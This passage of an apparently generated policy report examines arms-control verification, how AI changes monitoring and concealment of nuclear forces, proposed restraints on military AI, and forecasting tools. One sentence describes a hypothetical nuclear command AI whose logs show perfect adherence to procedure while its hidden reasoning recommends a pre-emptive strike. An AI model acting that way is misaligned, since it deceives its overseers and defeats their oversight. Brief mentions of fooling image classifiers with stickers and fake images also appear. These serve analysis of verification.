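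Admitting monitors to B raises τ, but it also lets A learn things that would help it attack B or build weapons suited to fighting it. Beyond some level of access, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, so B will not allow that much access. A deal is therefore possible only if the least access that reassures A is no more than the most that is safe for B.

Suppose access runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of detecting cheating equals the level of access. If A needs a 60% chance of detection, it needs access of 0.6. If B can safely allow only 0.5, they can't make a deal. Suppose AI then lets A get one and a half times as much evidence of cheating from the same access, so that A needs only 0.4. If AI also makes access more useful for planning an attack, and the safe level falls to 0.3, they still can't make a deal. If the safe level falls only to 0.45, any access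 between 0.4 and 0.45 will do. In this example, a deal is possible only if the factor by which AI improves detection is at least 1.2 times the factor by which it improves targeting.

The trade-off disappears if A can check B's compliance without B's help. B is then already exposed to A's satellites and spies, so an agreement adds no danger. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements without inspections in such cases, agreements with inspections where access reveals few other secrets, and no agreement otherwise.

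This argument has been tested against three periods. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, since the ships took years to build in open shipyards. They could not agree to limit air forces, because a factory that made airliners could also make bombers and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

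Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons. Inspections of the office or the palaces would have revealed how his security worked to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

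In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1987, provided for narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

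Officials in all three periods worried about the trade-off in their own papers and recordings, which is good evidence that it is real, but it is harder to show that the trade-off decided the outcome. A United States determined to remove Saddam might have rejected any deal, and the American officials of 1969 whom Maurer describes cared at least as much about which side a limit would favour as about how to verify it. New START is also harder to explain by the trade-off, because the war in Ukraine was new in the period between 2011 and 2023 and the inspection rules stayed the same. When Putin suspended the treaty, he complained that the West wanted to defeat Russia and kept trying to reach its nuclear sites. His complaint fits the theory, since the same information is more dangerous when a more hostile state has it, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Moscow was retaliating for American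 aid to Ukraine.

### Three questions about a monitoring technology

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) applies the model to monitoring technologies by asking whether each one lets a state see more without its rival's help, whether the state using it can prove what it did not collect, and whether it helps states hide things. Her answers for four technologies are roughly as follows.

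| Technology | Sees more without help | Can prove what it did not collect | Helps concealment | Effect on agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much more | Hardly matters, because they stay outside the country | Slightly, by showing a state what others can see | More likely |
| Drones | More, but the other side may shoot them down | No | Slightly, in the same way | Less likely if the agreement lets drones into the country |
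| 3D printing | Mixed | Yes, through the printer's digital records | Yes, because workshops can be small | Mixed |
| AI | More and faster, but with unpredictable failures | No | Yes, through fake images and camouflage | Less likely |

The second question is the hardest for AI. A state knows roughly what a human inspector sees and can choose where to point a fixed camera, but it knows much less about what a rival's software might infer by combining a harmless-looking picture with thousands of other pieces of intelligence. The rival could reassure it by showing how the software works, but the rival's armed forces may use the same code, and even the developers may not be able to explain all of the software's results.

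Vaynman describes research in which a few stickers made an image classifier misread a street sign. An American defence researcher suggested that an enemy might similarly make a classifier mistake a tank for a delivery truck. A state could also submit fake images as part of its treaty declarations. Other satellites would probably expose the fakes, but analysts might then have to spend time checking genuine images too.

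Vaynman wants rivals to develop monitoring software together, so that both know what it can do. Today they could also download the same openly available model and run it on commercial images, which would remove the need to reveal a secret algorithm. Neither method would stop a state from privately running a better program on the same images. Controlling the analysis is therefore less useful than controlling what the monitor collects, such as how sharp a picture is or when a satellite takes it. The INF sensor relied on control over collection.

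Her pessimism about AI applies mainly to agreements that need access inside a country. She expects AI to make agreements easier if they rely only on what a state can see from outside, and these attract much of the current interest.

### Satellites instead of inspectors

Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists propose keeping New START's limits without inspectors. The two governments would resume data exchanges and notifications, promise again not to interfere with satellites, and set up a body to settle disputes. They would also display their weapons to satellites, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

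| Weapon | What satellites can count | What the owner has to do | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | Silos and new construction | Open the doors that the other side picks | Whether the missile inside is a dummy |
| Mobile launchers | Launchers at their base | Mark them and bring them into view | How many are on patrol, and where |
| Submarines | Boats in port | Open the hatches; announce departures from underground bases | Whether every tube is loaded |
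| Heavy bombers | Aircraft in the open | Paint a code on each one | Aircraft under a roof |
| Warheads on missiles | Objects on a missile's front section | Take off the nose cover as a satellite passes | Which objects are nuclear |
| Warheads in storage | Unusual traffic at a depot | Restrict traffic; lay sand or chains across the roads | How many are inside |

AI would do the routine monitoring. Software would detect, classify and count the bombers in images from radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night. When the sky was clear, it would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the bombers' codes. Other software would compare successive radar images of a depot to look for disturbed ground. A truck that shifted a chain on the access road would leave a trace even if no satellite was overhead when it passed.

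Morić and Korda give no error rate for the aircraft software, and even small errors would matter. Suppose a country has 60 bombers, exactly as many as a treaty allows, and 1,000 other aircraft. A program that recognises 95 percent of the bombers and mistakes 1 percent of the other aircraft for bombers will report 57 real bombers and 10 false ones. The total of 67 would look like a violation. But an analyst could check 67 images in an afternoon, so the program is useful for deciding where to look even if its count is not accurate enough to support an accusation.

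Some limits are physical. The best ordinary commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. In one such image of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective seals. An American spy satellite image that Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of 10 centimetres or better. An image that sharp would probably show whether a silo held a missile, unless the owner had put a decoy inside.

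The time between satellite passes also limits monitoring. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. A satellite that passed every 24 hours would catch half of all loadings that began at random times, but a cheating state that knew the orbit could start just after one pass and finish before the next. To catch every loading, the gaps between passes must be shorter than the loading time, and Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites alone pass often enough.

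Remote checks could also be more frequent than inspections, because they disturb a base less. Suppose 40 of a country's 400 missiles carry extra warheads. If the other side checks ten random missiles, it has about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one violation. With 30 checks, the chance is 96 percent. These figures assume the owner has no time to remove the extra warheads after learning which missiles the other side has picked.

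A counting rule could avoid these displays by counting every missile of one type as carrying the same number of warheads. American submarine missiles carry four or five on average and can carry eight. If the rule counted four per missile, the navy could load eight without breaking it. If it counted eight, 193 missiles would use up nearly the whole limit of 1,550, even if most carried only four.

Morić and Korda admit that their system would at first detect cheating less reliably than inspections did, but they expect it to nearly match them over time. That is plausible for launchers, which the United States could already follow fairly well, but less convincing for warheads, where the loss of inspections did the most damage. Counting warheads requires the most cooperation from the owner, and even with that cooperation, satellites can only set an upper limit on the number.

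The proposal faces the same trade-off. Opening a silo reveals little, because everyone knows where the silos are. Displaying mobile launchers is riskier, because it would give the other side a steady supply of labelled pictures for training tracking software. Morić and Korda would let crews hide or remove the markings before going on patrol. This would keep the code out of satellite images, but software could still recognise the truck by its shape.

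The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes an even looser arrangement, in which a state would announce its own limit, for example on the number of missiles in its silos, and publish a procedure for others to check it with commercial satellites. This needs no treaty, but it works only for a state that wants others to believe it, and only for weapons it is willing to leave in view.

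### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia and launched from cargo trucks nearby. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that independent analysts at Jane's confirmed at least 22 as destroyed or heavily damaged, and puts the loss at 18 percent or more of Russia's long-range bombers.

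AI's role in Ukraine's "Spiderweb" drone attack on Russian bombers is uncertain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* says the drones found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* that operators reportedly chose the targets themselves. He added that a person on a hill with binoculars could have confirmed the bombers were there. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do, but it helps show how a threat to a weapon can make the weapon harder to count.

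| Link in the chain | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| First-order effect | At least 22 aircraft destroyed or badly damaged | More such attacks, including on other countries' bombers |
| Second-order consequence | A muted official reaction, and no public sign of a new nuclear posture in the first days | Russia spreads its bombers over more bases and puts them under cover |
| Third-order consequence | None reported in the first days | Satellites see fewer bombers, and outside estimates become less certain |

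In the first days after the attack, it was too early to tell whether Russia would build new hangars. Like any state that fears losing its forces, Russia has reason to hide them, but its motive here is more conventional than nuclear, because it uses the same bombers and crews to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine. Bombers make up only about a tenth of its long-range nuclear launchers, and both Hoffmann and Podvig think the attack left its ability to retaliate intact.

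New START allowed both countries to keep their bombers in hangars at any time. Podvig pointed this out after the attack, when some people on social media claimed that the treaty had forced Russia to leave its bombers in the open, where satellites could count them. The countries had to display an aircraft only if they wanted it to count as eliminated, in which case they cut it up and left the pieces in view for at least 60 days.

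His correction also shows why shelters matter more now. Under New START, hangars did little to hinder monitoring because each side declared where its bombers were, and inspectors could visit a base and read the tag on an aircraft. Satellites alone can monitor bombers only when they are outside.

Suppose Russia has 60 heavy bombers, leaves 20 in the open and builds 40 hangars for the rest. An observer who can't tell how many hangars are full still knows that the total is at most 60. But a state that fears attack will want empty hangars too, so that the enemy wastes drones on them. Building 40 more hangars would help protect the bombers but make the count useless, because the total could then be anything from 20 to 100.

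The two sides could agree that Russia would open ten hangars, chosen by the other side, whenever a satellite was due to pass overhead. If 40 of the 80 hangars were occupied, about five of the ten would contain a bomber, and if 70 were occupied, nearly nine would. Russia would expose only a few aircraft for a few minutes, but it would have to trust that the schedule did not reach Ukraine, which would not be a party to the agreement. An AI program could also narrow the range of possible bomber counts without Russia's help, by using months of radar images to work out which hangars the aircraft use. Russia would try to prevent that, because the same list would help anyone planning another attack.

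## Agreements and restraints on military AI, and what can be checked

New START limited objects that a satellite or an inspector could count. Military AI is mostly software, which its owner can copy or alter without any outward sign, and the same program may run on a warship and in a warehouse. Governments have found it easier to make promises about such software than to work out how to check that those promises are kept.

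### Why software is hard to limit

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. If it is low, a monitor has to look more closely to catch cheating. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in other military and economic activity. If it is high, a closer look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

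States can often manage a technology that is hard to distinguish from civilian ones, or one that is deeply integrated into their forces. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, but governments admit inspectors to nuclear plants because inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of their forces. Warships are central to a navy, but the interwar naval treaties needed no inspectors, partly because battleships are easy to tell from freighters. The trade-off between transparency and security is worst when a technology has both properties.

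| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Prospects for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Easy, because silos look nothing like space-launch sites | Low | Good, and satellites can do much of the checking |
| Biotechnology | Hard, because one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon | High in medicine and industry | A treaty bans biological weapons but has no standing inspection system |
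| Autonomous weapons | Hard, because many drones resemble commercial ones and a software update could make a remote-controlled drone autonomous | High and rising | Better for rules on use than for limits on numbers |
| Large computing clusters | The buildings are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify | Very high | Outsiders can estimate capacity but need the owner's help to learn its use |

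A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and for space flight. By the early 1970s its military missiles sat in silos, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons from 1978 onwards, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, the United States refused, and the talks failed.

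These cases fit the two variables well. But some hard-to-control technologies, such as motor vehicles, were never serious candidates for arms control, so the lack of agreements about them is weak evidence about whether limits were possible. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states may do better to limit behaviour than possession. Other countries can see a drone attack without reading the drone's software, though only after the harm is done.

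### What each restraint could achieve

Most proposed restraints on military AI limit behaviour or involve disclosing information. Each would interrupt a different step between a new capability and its consequences.

| Restraint | Link it interrupts | Possible evidence of compliance | How the danger could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | A threatened state automates its retaliation | Published procedures; exercises that others may watch | A person approves whatever the software reports |
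| No attacks on nuclear forces, and no tracking of them | Better surveillance makes a rival fear for its second strike | Ships and drones stay out of agreed areas | The tracking software is ready and needs only fresh data |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | A conventional attack looks like the start of a nuclear one | Satellites and bases with one declared role | Both networks depend on the same AI model |
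| An incidents agreement for autonomous systems | A malfunction provokes retaliation | Prompt reports; each side's own radar tracks | A state passes off deliberate probes as malfunctions |
| Shared testing standards | Unreliable software gives a false warning | Joint tests on agreed data | A state tests one version and fields another |
| Declaration of large training runs | Fear of a secret lead tempts a rival to attack early | Chip inventories, electricity use and computer logs | Runs below the threshold become as powerful as those above it |

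A pledge to keep humans in control is easy to satisfy formally. The Soviet Perimeter system would have complied, at least on the account in which an officer in a bunker made the final decision. A president who launched because of one program's warning would also comply, and automation bias makes that a real danger. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards. For example, a safeguard might require that officers see the original sensor readings, or that two warning programs be trained on different data.

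Proving that such safeguards exist could itself be dangerous. Foreign observers who timed an exercise would learn how long a state's leaders need to decide, which would help a rival whose missiles could arrive sooner. Computer logs would reveal less, but they may be unreliable because they do not necessarily record how a model reached its answer. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) imagine a nuclear command system whose logs show perfect adherence to procedure while its actual reasoning leads it to recommend a pre-emptive strike.

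They also argue that a state should want its enemies to keep humans in charge, even humans it distrusts, because fully automated forces would be more dangerous. This gives rivals a selfish reason to support the pledge, although a state can want restraint from its rival without accepting the same restraint itself.

Attacks on nuclear forces are easier to detect than failures of human control. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. But the agreement protects only the installations on the lists, and listing a secret missile base would reveal its location to the other side. A ban on tracking nuclear forces would be weaker still, because software can learn how launchers move from images that a state collected for other reasons. States would do better to restrict collection close to the forces they want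 to protect. For example, navies could agree to keep underwater drones out of the waters where missile submarines patrol, since the submarines' own navy would be looking for intruders there anyway. This would not protect mobile launchers, which satellites can observe.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks makes accidental escalation less likely but a deliberate attack easier. Suppose a state can send nuclear orders through any of 20 communications satellites that also carry conventional traffic. An enemy would have to disable all 20 to block the orders, but hitting even one in a conventional war could look like a nuclear attack. If the state moves its nuclear traffic to four dedicated satellites, the enemy can spare them in a conventional war, but it also knows which four to destroy in a nuclear one. The Pentagon has been moving toward integration. Fujimoto and Benz describe its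 strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces, in which AI helps sort the information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control.

### Incidents and tests

The usual model for an incidents agreement is the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 for their navies. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, and officers from the two sides met regularly to discuss violations. A version for autonomous systems could require operators to keep the systems a set distance from a border and report any loss of control at once. Because the owner of a malfunctioning machine may be unable to explain the failure, Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree, before they deploy such weapons, on how to communicate.

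A neighbour can seldom tell from a single border crossing whether a drone's owner is lying, but it can from a series of them. Suppose a state makes 10,000 drone flights a year near a border and says that one flight in 5,000 strays across by mistake. Its neighbour should expect about two crossings a year. If the errors are independent, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 900. A neighbour that counted eight could conclude that the software was much worse than the owner had said or that some crossings were deliberate, and either would justify a complaint. The method requires an honest count of flights, which the neighbour could partly check by radar.

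An incidents agreement is a *confidence-building measure*, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, presents such measures as a way to reduce the risk of wars that begin in misinterpretation. The workshop left unclear what would persuade different states to adopt them. An offer to share data might attract some governments, for instance, but the United States and China already have plenty. Avoiding a war that neither side wants seems a better incentive, and an incidents agreement serves that aim directly.

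Perry World House points out that companies developed much of the technology in military AI, so some of the standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement can refer to them without exposing a classified programme. But the amount of testing needed for nuclear warning would be a problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. They would have to start again after a major software update.

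States could also share collections of past false alarms at little risk, but sharing tests for recognising military trucks would help each side find the other's launchers.

### Declaring large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines a demanding agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and would prohibit undeclared runs above that level. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if the two did not match.

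Both countries could still develop more capable AI under the agreement, but each would get warning, which might reduce the temptation to sabotage a project out of fear. Daley assumes that both want this arrangement, but a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give it away.

The information serves as a warning only if it arrives in time for others to respond. Suppose a prohibited run takes 100 days, operators report every 90 days, and the secretariat needs 30 days to investigate a discrepancy. A run that began just after one report could finish before the secretariat confirmed the violation, and its owner could already have copied the model. With weekly reports, the secretariat would confirm the violation within about 37 days, leaving about 63 days to respond before the run ended.

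The threshold would also go out of date. If developers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, after three years a training run just below the limit could match one that would have needed about eight times the limit when the two governments signed. Some models also gain abilities from extra computation during use, without further training. Daley therefore treats training computation as a temporary indicator that the parties would have to revise.

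A company could split a large training run among several sites to avoid declaring it, but the most serious gap for nuclear stability may be small models. A program that recognises missile launchers in radar images can be far smaller than a leading language model, so its training could fall well below any practical threshold for declaration. Declarations therefore address the fear that a rival is ahead in AI generally much better than the fear that it has a particular tracking system.

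Fujimoto and Benz would limit computation for military AI only, partly to spare civilian innovation. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in general ones, and call for research to test this. However, their proposal would make the difficulty of telling military from civilian AI a bigger problem. A monitor would have to establish each run's purpose as well as its size, and a general model trained for office work can later be used to plan military operations.

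### How demands for proof can defeat themselves

Daley's main argument is that the problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what a monitor can see, which leaves the monitor less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which revives the fear of espionage.

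AI speeds up this loop because it can extract secrets from seemingly harmless data. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a war. An inspected state must also consider what future software might extract from the records it hands over today, so it may offer less access as the monitor's tools improve, even if the monitor asks for nothing new.

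His historical example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

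Opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real way to cheat, by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity that muffled the shock. How well this would work depended on the geology and on whether anyone could dig such a cavity unnoticed. Critics stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed the chance of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with people citing every imaginable evasion as a reason to call the whole agreement unverifiable.

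The demands in this loop can level off. Suppose the monitor asks for 10 units of extra access, and the host responds by withholding 6 units of other information. The monitor then asks for those 6 as well, the host withholds another 3.6, and so on, until the demands add up to 25 units. If the host can tolerate only 20, the agreement fails. If better protection of its secrets halves the host's reaction, so that it withholds 3 units in response to the first 10, the total falls to about 14, which the host can tolerate. But if the host withholds 12 units in response to the first 10, each demand is larger than the last, and no amount of access is enough.

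Daley says that his remedies would only slow the loop, but this example suggests that slowing it may be enough. He also says little about how inspections usually apply to both sides, which limits what each side demands. The United States gave up on "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections in the 1980s for that reason, and American AI companies would have similar doubts about Chinese access to their data centres.

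### Technical attempts to break the loop

Daley calls his first remedy *filterability*. A monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. For example, the system would report whether a data centre exceeded its limit last month without revealing the workload. Cryptography can already limit what such an exchange reveals, under stated assumptions. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would protect a whole monitoring system from a determined government. It also cannot stop that government from combining the answers with satellite images and stolen documents.

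Special hardware on AI chips could provide the answers, if both sides trusted it. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to build that trust, including an open design in which experts from rival countries justify each choice. If the rivals cannot work together, each could make its own security processor, and the chip would shut down whenever the two processors' outputs differed. If one country then used a hidden flaw in its own processor, the other's processor would expose it, but both countries would still have to trust the casing and the mechanism that compares the outputs.

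Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one tampered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000. Sampling therefore works against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because the state would need many tampered chips. It offers almost no protection against theft of a finished model, because one compromised device might be enough, according to Aarne and Petrie.

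Researchers disagree about how much of the experience of nuclear arms control applies to military AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, checks on the hardware behind very large AI projects would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Fujimoto and Benz object that missile treaties relied on physical measurements, such as the neutrons from a warhead, and that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. Chips and electricity are physical, so inspectors may be able to establish how much computation took place, but a treaty could not reliably promise to verify how the resulting model will behave in a crisis.

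Joint experiments could reduce disagreement about verification before governments take fixed positions. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley wants a much faster equivalent for AI, in which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists measure what each verification system detects and what information it leaks. Trusted specialists would also test claims about evasion under conditions both sides had accepted, without publishing instructions for cheating. Opponents could still reject the results, but they would find it harder to argue that an untested way of cheating makes verification unworkable.

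### Where diplomacy stands

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no means of checking it. Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but most nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained. Perry World House observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, yet have not formally committed to renouncing one. It thinks AI in nuclear forces may nevertheless offer better prospects for agreement than other AI or nuclear questions, and it is looking for measures that Beijing might accept. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders could take up the subject in the dialogue they promised in Shenzhen.

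Talks on autonomous weapons are further along. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had already proposed that the convention's members negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted one in 2027.

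JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the convention's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument, but postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to Russian opposition. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

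Under a consensus rule, any state can block an agreement, however many others support it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. They could write a treaty outside the consensus process, as other governments did for landmines in 1997, but it would probably not bind the military powers whose drones most worry nuclear planners.

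Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might miss much of the danger to nuclear stability. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software that finds a mobile launcher and recommends an attack to an officer appears to fall outside that description, but it could do as much as an autonomous weapon to make a rival fear for its second-strike capability. The treaty would apply more directly to accidents between armed machines.

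### Whether governments should wait

Governments usually limit a weapon only after at least one of them has it. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) attributes this partly to secrecy. A country with a new technology hides it so that others cannot copy it, and its rivals hide their progress too, so the leading country cannot tell how soon they will catch up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually close to deployment or already in use, and the country is in a competition it cannot win.

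Secrecy can produce this delay. Suppose the leader gains 10 if its lead lasts, loses 5 if a rival catches up and an arms race follows, and gains 1 from an early agreement. It should prefer the agreement if it thinks its lead has less than a 40 percent chance of lasting. If the true chance is 20 percent, racing is worth −2 on average. But if the rival's programme is well hidden and the leader puts the chance at 80 percent, it expects to gain 7 from racing and refuses to negotiate. On Canfil's account, early control attracts only unusually far-sighted leaders who have reason to think their advantage will be brief.

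Canfil's theory does not fit AI neatly. Companies release their models and publish their scores, and the American lead over China appears to be a matter of months, so Washington has more reason to expect a short lead than it would with a secret weapon. Yet it opposed an immediate treaty mandate in Geneva. American officials may expect the lead to grow, or they may know less about China's classified military systems than about its commercial models. Russia is harder to fit into the theory, because it resists binding rules without leading in AI. It is also fighting a war in which drones are essential, which is reason enough to avoid limits on them. The theory probably explains some of the delay, but a state can also refuse an agreement because it wants to use the weapon.

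The opposing view is that agreement is easier before armies and companies come to depend on a technology. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, describes a difficulty with this, called the Collingridge dilemma. Few people know early on what a technology will do, and by the time its effects are clearer, habits and investments have formed around it that make change harder.

The history of rockets and satellites suggests that the timing of arms control should depend on whether military uses of a technology are becoming easier or harder to distinguish from other uses. Waiting helped with missiles because military and civilian rockets grew easier to tell apart. With satellites, the early ban on nuclear weapons in orbit succeeded, while the later attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons failed. AI in nuclear command is probably becoming harder to distinguish from other military AI, since the Pentagon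 wants to connect nuclear and conventional networks. This favours early agreement on human control and on keeping nuclear and conventional systems separate, even if the first version is crude.

Perry World House adds that such an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as AI models do, because armed forces adopt AI slowly. Monitoring of computing power is more urgent to start early, because every ordinary AI chip that manufacturers sell is one more without Aarne and Petrie's special hardware.

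## Tracing consequences with diagrams, models and forecasts

A government that wants to negotiate limits on a technology before armies depend on it has to judge its consequences while there is still little evidence. Planners use some tools to identify possible consequences and others to estimate how likely or dangerous those consequences are.

| Tool | What goes in | What the analyst does | What comes out | Typical failure |
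|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures wheel | A capability or event; a group's judgment | Writes its effects around it, then the effects of each effect | A map of possible consequences | Likely and far-fetched consequences look alike |
| Causal loop diagram | Variables and beliefs about how they influence one another | Joins them with signed arrows and looks for circles | A picture of which responses feed on themselves | It shows direction but not strength or speed |
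| Cross-impact analysis | Events, their probabilities, and how each changes the others | Decides the events in random order, adjusting the rest, many times over | Revised probabilities | It counts the same influence twice |
| Scenario planning | A few major uncertainties | Combines them into stories and tests plans against each | Plans that work in several futures | A vivid story seems likelier than it is |
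| Net assessment | Both sides' forces, doctrines, geography and trends | Compares how they would fare against each other | A judgment of where each side is gaining or losing | The comparison leaves out a weapon that matters |
| Force-exchange model | Numbers, accuracy and vulnerability of weapons | Calculates losses for striking first and second | The size of the incentive to strike first | It assumes calm leaders with correct information |
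| Probability forecast | A question with a deadline and a clear answer | Estimates, updates and later scores the estimate | A probability | Rare events leave too few results to score |

### One capability on a futures wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 while studying education. Glenn (2021) explains in *The Futures Wheel* that a group writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what necessarily goes with it. The answers form the first ring. The leader then tells the group to forget the item in the middle and name the likely effects of each answer. These effects form the second ring, and the group adds further rings in the same way.

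Suppose the item in the middle is state A's new AI software for tracking state B's mobile launchers. The three rings show its first-order effects, second-order consequences and third-order consequences, and each row of the table is one path outward.

| First-order effect | Second-order consequence | Third-order consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A finds launchers faster | B adopts launch on warning | A sees the new posture as a threat, and an arms agreement fails |
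| A finds launchers faster | B digs tunnels for its launchers | Nobody outside B can count them |
| A sees that most launchers are still in garrison | A keeps its own forces at normal alert | A crisis calms down |
| A can count launchers without inspectors | B accepts limits because nobody has to visit its bases | An agreement becomes easier to reach |

The wheel shows an agreement becoming both harder and easier to reach. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be useful. A consultant's wheel on rising software costs, made for the US National Security Agency, had "more control" and "less control" in the same ring, which drew attention to a choice managers had to make. In the launcher example, the contradiction raises the question of whether B will respond to being visible by hiding or by negotiating.

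A group can write down every suggested consequence and edit later, or include only those that everyone finds plausible. The second method keeps out wild speculation, but it also lets any of nine generalists veto a consequence proposed by the one person who knows how B's missile force works. Neither method shows timing well. B could put nets over its launchers this week but would need years to dig tunnels, yet both responses belong in the same ring.

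Groups often draw on history to fill in a wheel. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the nuclear age to draw lessons for AI, and argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ. A policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software still offers a useful lesson. Some of the works offer lessons a group might not think of by itself. One combines a model of arms races with a model of patent races, and finds that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

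### Effects that return to their cause

Some consequences on a futures wheel feed back into the event at its centre. In Glenn's example, a new highway attracts drivers, the drivers cause congestion, and the congestion leads to more highways. Causal loop diagrams suit such cases better. They come from system dynamics, a way of modelling organisations that Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the 1950s.

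Each arrow in the diagram has a plus sign if the two things it connects rise and fall together, and a minus sign if one falls when the other rises. A loop counteracts any change if it has an odd number of minus signs, and amplifies it if it has an even number or none.

| Loop that begins with A tracking launchers better | Minus signs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| B fears for its launchers (+), B hides them (+), A tracks them less well (−) | One | Counteracts |
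| B fears for its launchers (+), B builds more (+), A feels threatened (+), A spends more on tracking (+), A tracks better (+) | None | Reinforces |
| B fears for its launchers (+), B shares less information (+), A knows less about B's forces (−), A spends more on tracking (−), A tracks better (+) | Two | Reinforces |

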